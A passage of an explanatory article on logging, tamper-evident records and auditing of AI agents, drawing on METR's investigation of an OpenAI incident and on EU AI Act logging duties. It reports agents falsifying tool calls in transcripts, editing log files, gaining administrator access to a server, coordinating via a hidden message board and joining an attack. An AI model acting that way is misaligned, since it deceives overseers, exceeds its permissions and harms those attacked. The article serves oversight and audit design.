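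For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much larger set of transcripts, which brought the total to about 1,300, covering slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The investigators learned only then that some agents had falsified tool calls in their transcripts, so that an agent could appear to run one command while running another. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The cases it found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

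The transcripts didn't record when individual actions happened, so the investigators estimated the times from occasions when an agent had seen a clock. They also couldn't run the model responsible for about 95% of the activity. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

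OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, including one it had asked them to add. It could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited the report to 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private version. The investigators marked their paraphrases and stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free model access from OpenAI.

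METR calls the arrangement an excellent precedent. It stands by its findings but acknowledges that it was concerned about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced its decisions about wording and redactions. Some readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong were more critical. One argued against calling the report independent because OpenAI had the power to redact, and asked for the kind of access US air-crash investigators have. Another pointed out that OpenAI had invited the investigators back twice when the original data proved insufficient.

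### Logging duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, which include many systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, when designing the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, to help people identify risks and monitor its operation |
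| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months unless other law says otherwise |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control on the same terms |

These duties were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, delayed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The refund agent probably falls outside both groups, but an agent that decides who gets a loan could fall in the first.

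Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a record of relevant events, not necessarily every prompt and message. It specifies the minimum contents of the log only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Under Article 21, a regulator can request a provider's logs and must treat them as confidential. An operator can therefore be required to keep a log and show it to a regulator without having to publish it.

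### A sealed record with narrower exports

The shop can meet both needs by keeping one complete record under tight control and producing smaller exports from it. To make later changes detectable, it can link the entries in a hash chain:

hashₙ = H(hashₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

H is a hash function, and ‖ joins the two pieces of text. If someone changes the third of ten entries, the stored hashes from the third onwards no longer match. Someone who controls the entire log could recalculate the hashes, so the shop should regularly send the latest one to an outside party, such as its auditor. The auditor can then detect changes to any entry that hash covers.

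A hash chain can't verify that an entry was true when the software recorded it. It would have preserved the OpenAI agents' falsified tool calls. The shop therefore needs a second source that the agent can't change, such as the payment service's list of refunds. The logging software should also run where the agent can't reach it. Some of OpenAI's agents edited log files in their own containers, but this didn't affect the transcripts METR read, because a separate mechanism had written them.

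The chain can also support redacted exports. For each field, the shop hashes the value together with a random number, puts the hash into the chain, and stores the value and the random number separately. An export contains the value and random number for each field the reader is allowed to see, and only the hash for the rest. The reader can check the visible fields against the sealed record and count the hidden ones. The random number stops the reader from finding a hidden limit by hashing likely values until one matches.

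| Reader | What they receive |
|---|---|
| Engineer | A redacted trace; the full record of one run if a second person approves the request |
| Customer | Their own messages, the decision, the main reason for it and a way to challenge it |
| Public | Totals such as refunds paid, decisions reversed and serious incidents |
| Auditor or investigator | Search access to the full record, under a duty of confidentiality |

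The shop should log each time someone opens the full record, including who and why, and store those entries where that person can't edit them. The people who run the storage should not have the keys that decrypt the text.

It is harder to decide how long to keep logs. Stored text can leak, as Together AI's samples of customers' prompts did, and data protection law limits how long an operator can keep personal data. But investigators may need old records. OpenAI traced the first message its agents left for one another to 12 May, 69 days before it linked them to the attack. A log that kept only the last 30 days would have lost that message. The shop could delete most message text after a fixed period but suspend deletion for any run connected with a complaint or an incident. If it deletes a field's value and random number but keeps the hash, the chain still works.

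### Who decides what to withhold

An operator that wants to hide weaknesses from attackers may also want to hide mistakes from everyone else. The retry in the refund agent's trace could help an attacker, but it is also evidence that the shop may have paid twice. If the shop removed all error types from its exports for security reasons, it would hide that evidence along with the weakness.

The same conflict applies to the record of how people responded. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to agents that were using an internal server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after another alert, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to the server, and it took the server offline. It resumed its hacking tests two days later. These facts are public because OpenAI disclosed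 them. The investigators had no mandate to examine OpenAI's safeguards or the company's own investigation, so they couldn't check whether the account was complete.

OpenAI reports that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An outsider would need access to the original reasoning and the monitoring system to test that claim.

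The operator should therefore not be the only judge of what an investigator can see. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log serious incidents systematically and wants independent researchers to investigate them, or at least review the company's investigation. For the refund shop, someone outside the team that built the agent could set the redaction rules before any incident and give a reason for withholding each type of field. An auditor with the full record could then state whether any omission changes the conclusions, as METR did in its report. Redactions should be marked, unlike those in RedAct's traces, which look like ordinary text.

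The auditor should also choose which runs to examine, because a selection of accurate logs can still leave out the important runs. METR's test of the transcripts suggests a way to check for omissions. The auditor can draw random refunds from the payment service's list and look for each one in the agent's log. If 5% of the refunds are missing from the log, a sample of 100 has a 0.6% chance of containing none of them. If 1% are missing, that chance rises to 37%, and the auditor needs a sample of about 300 to reduce it to 5%.
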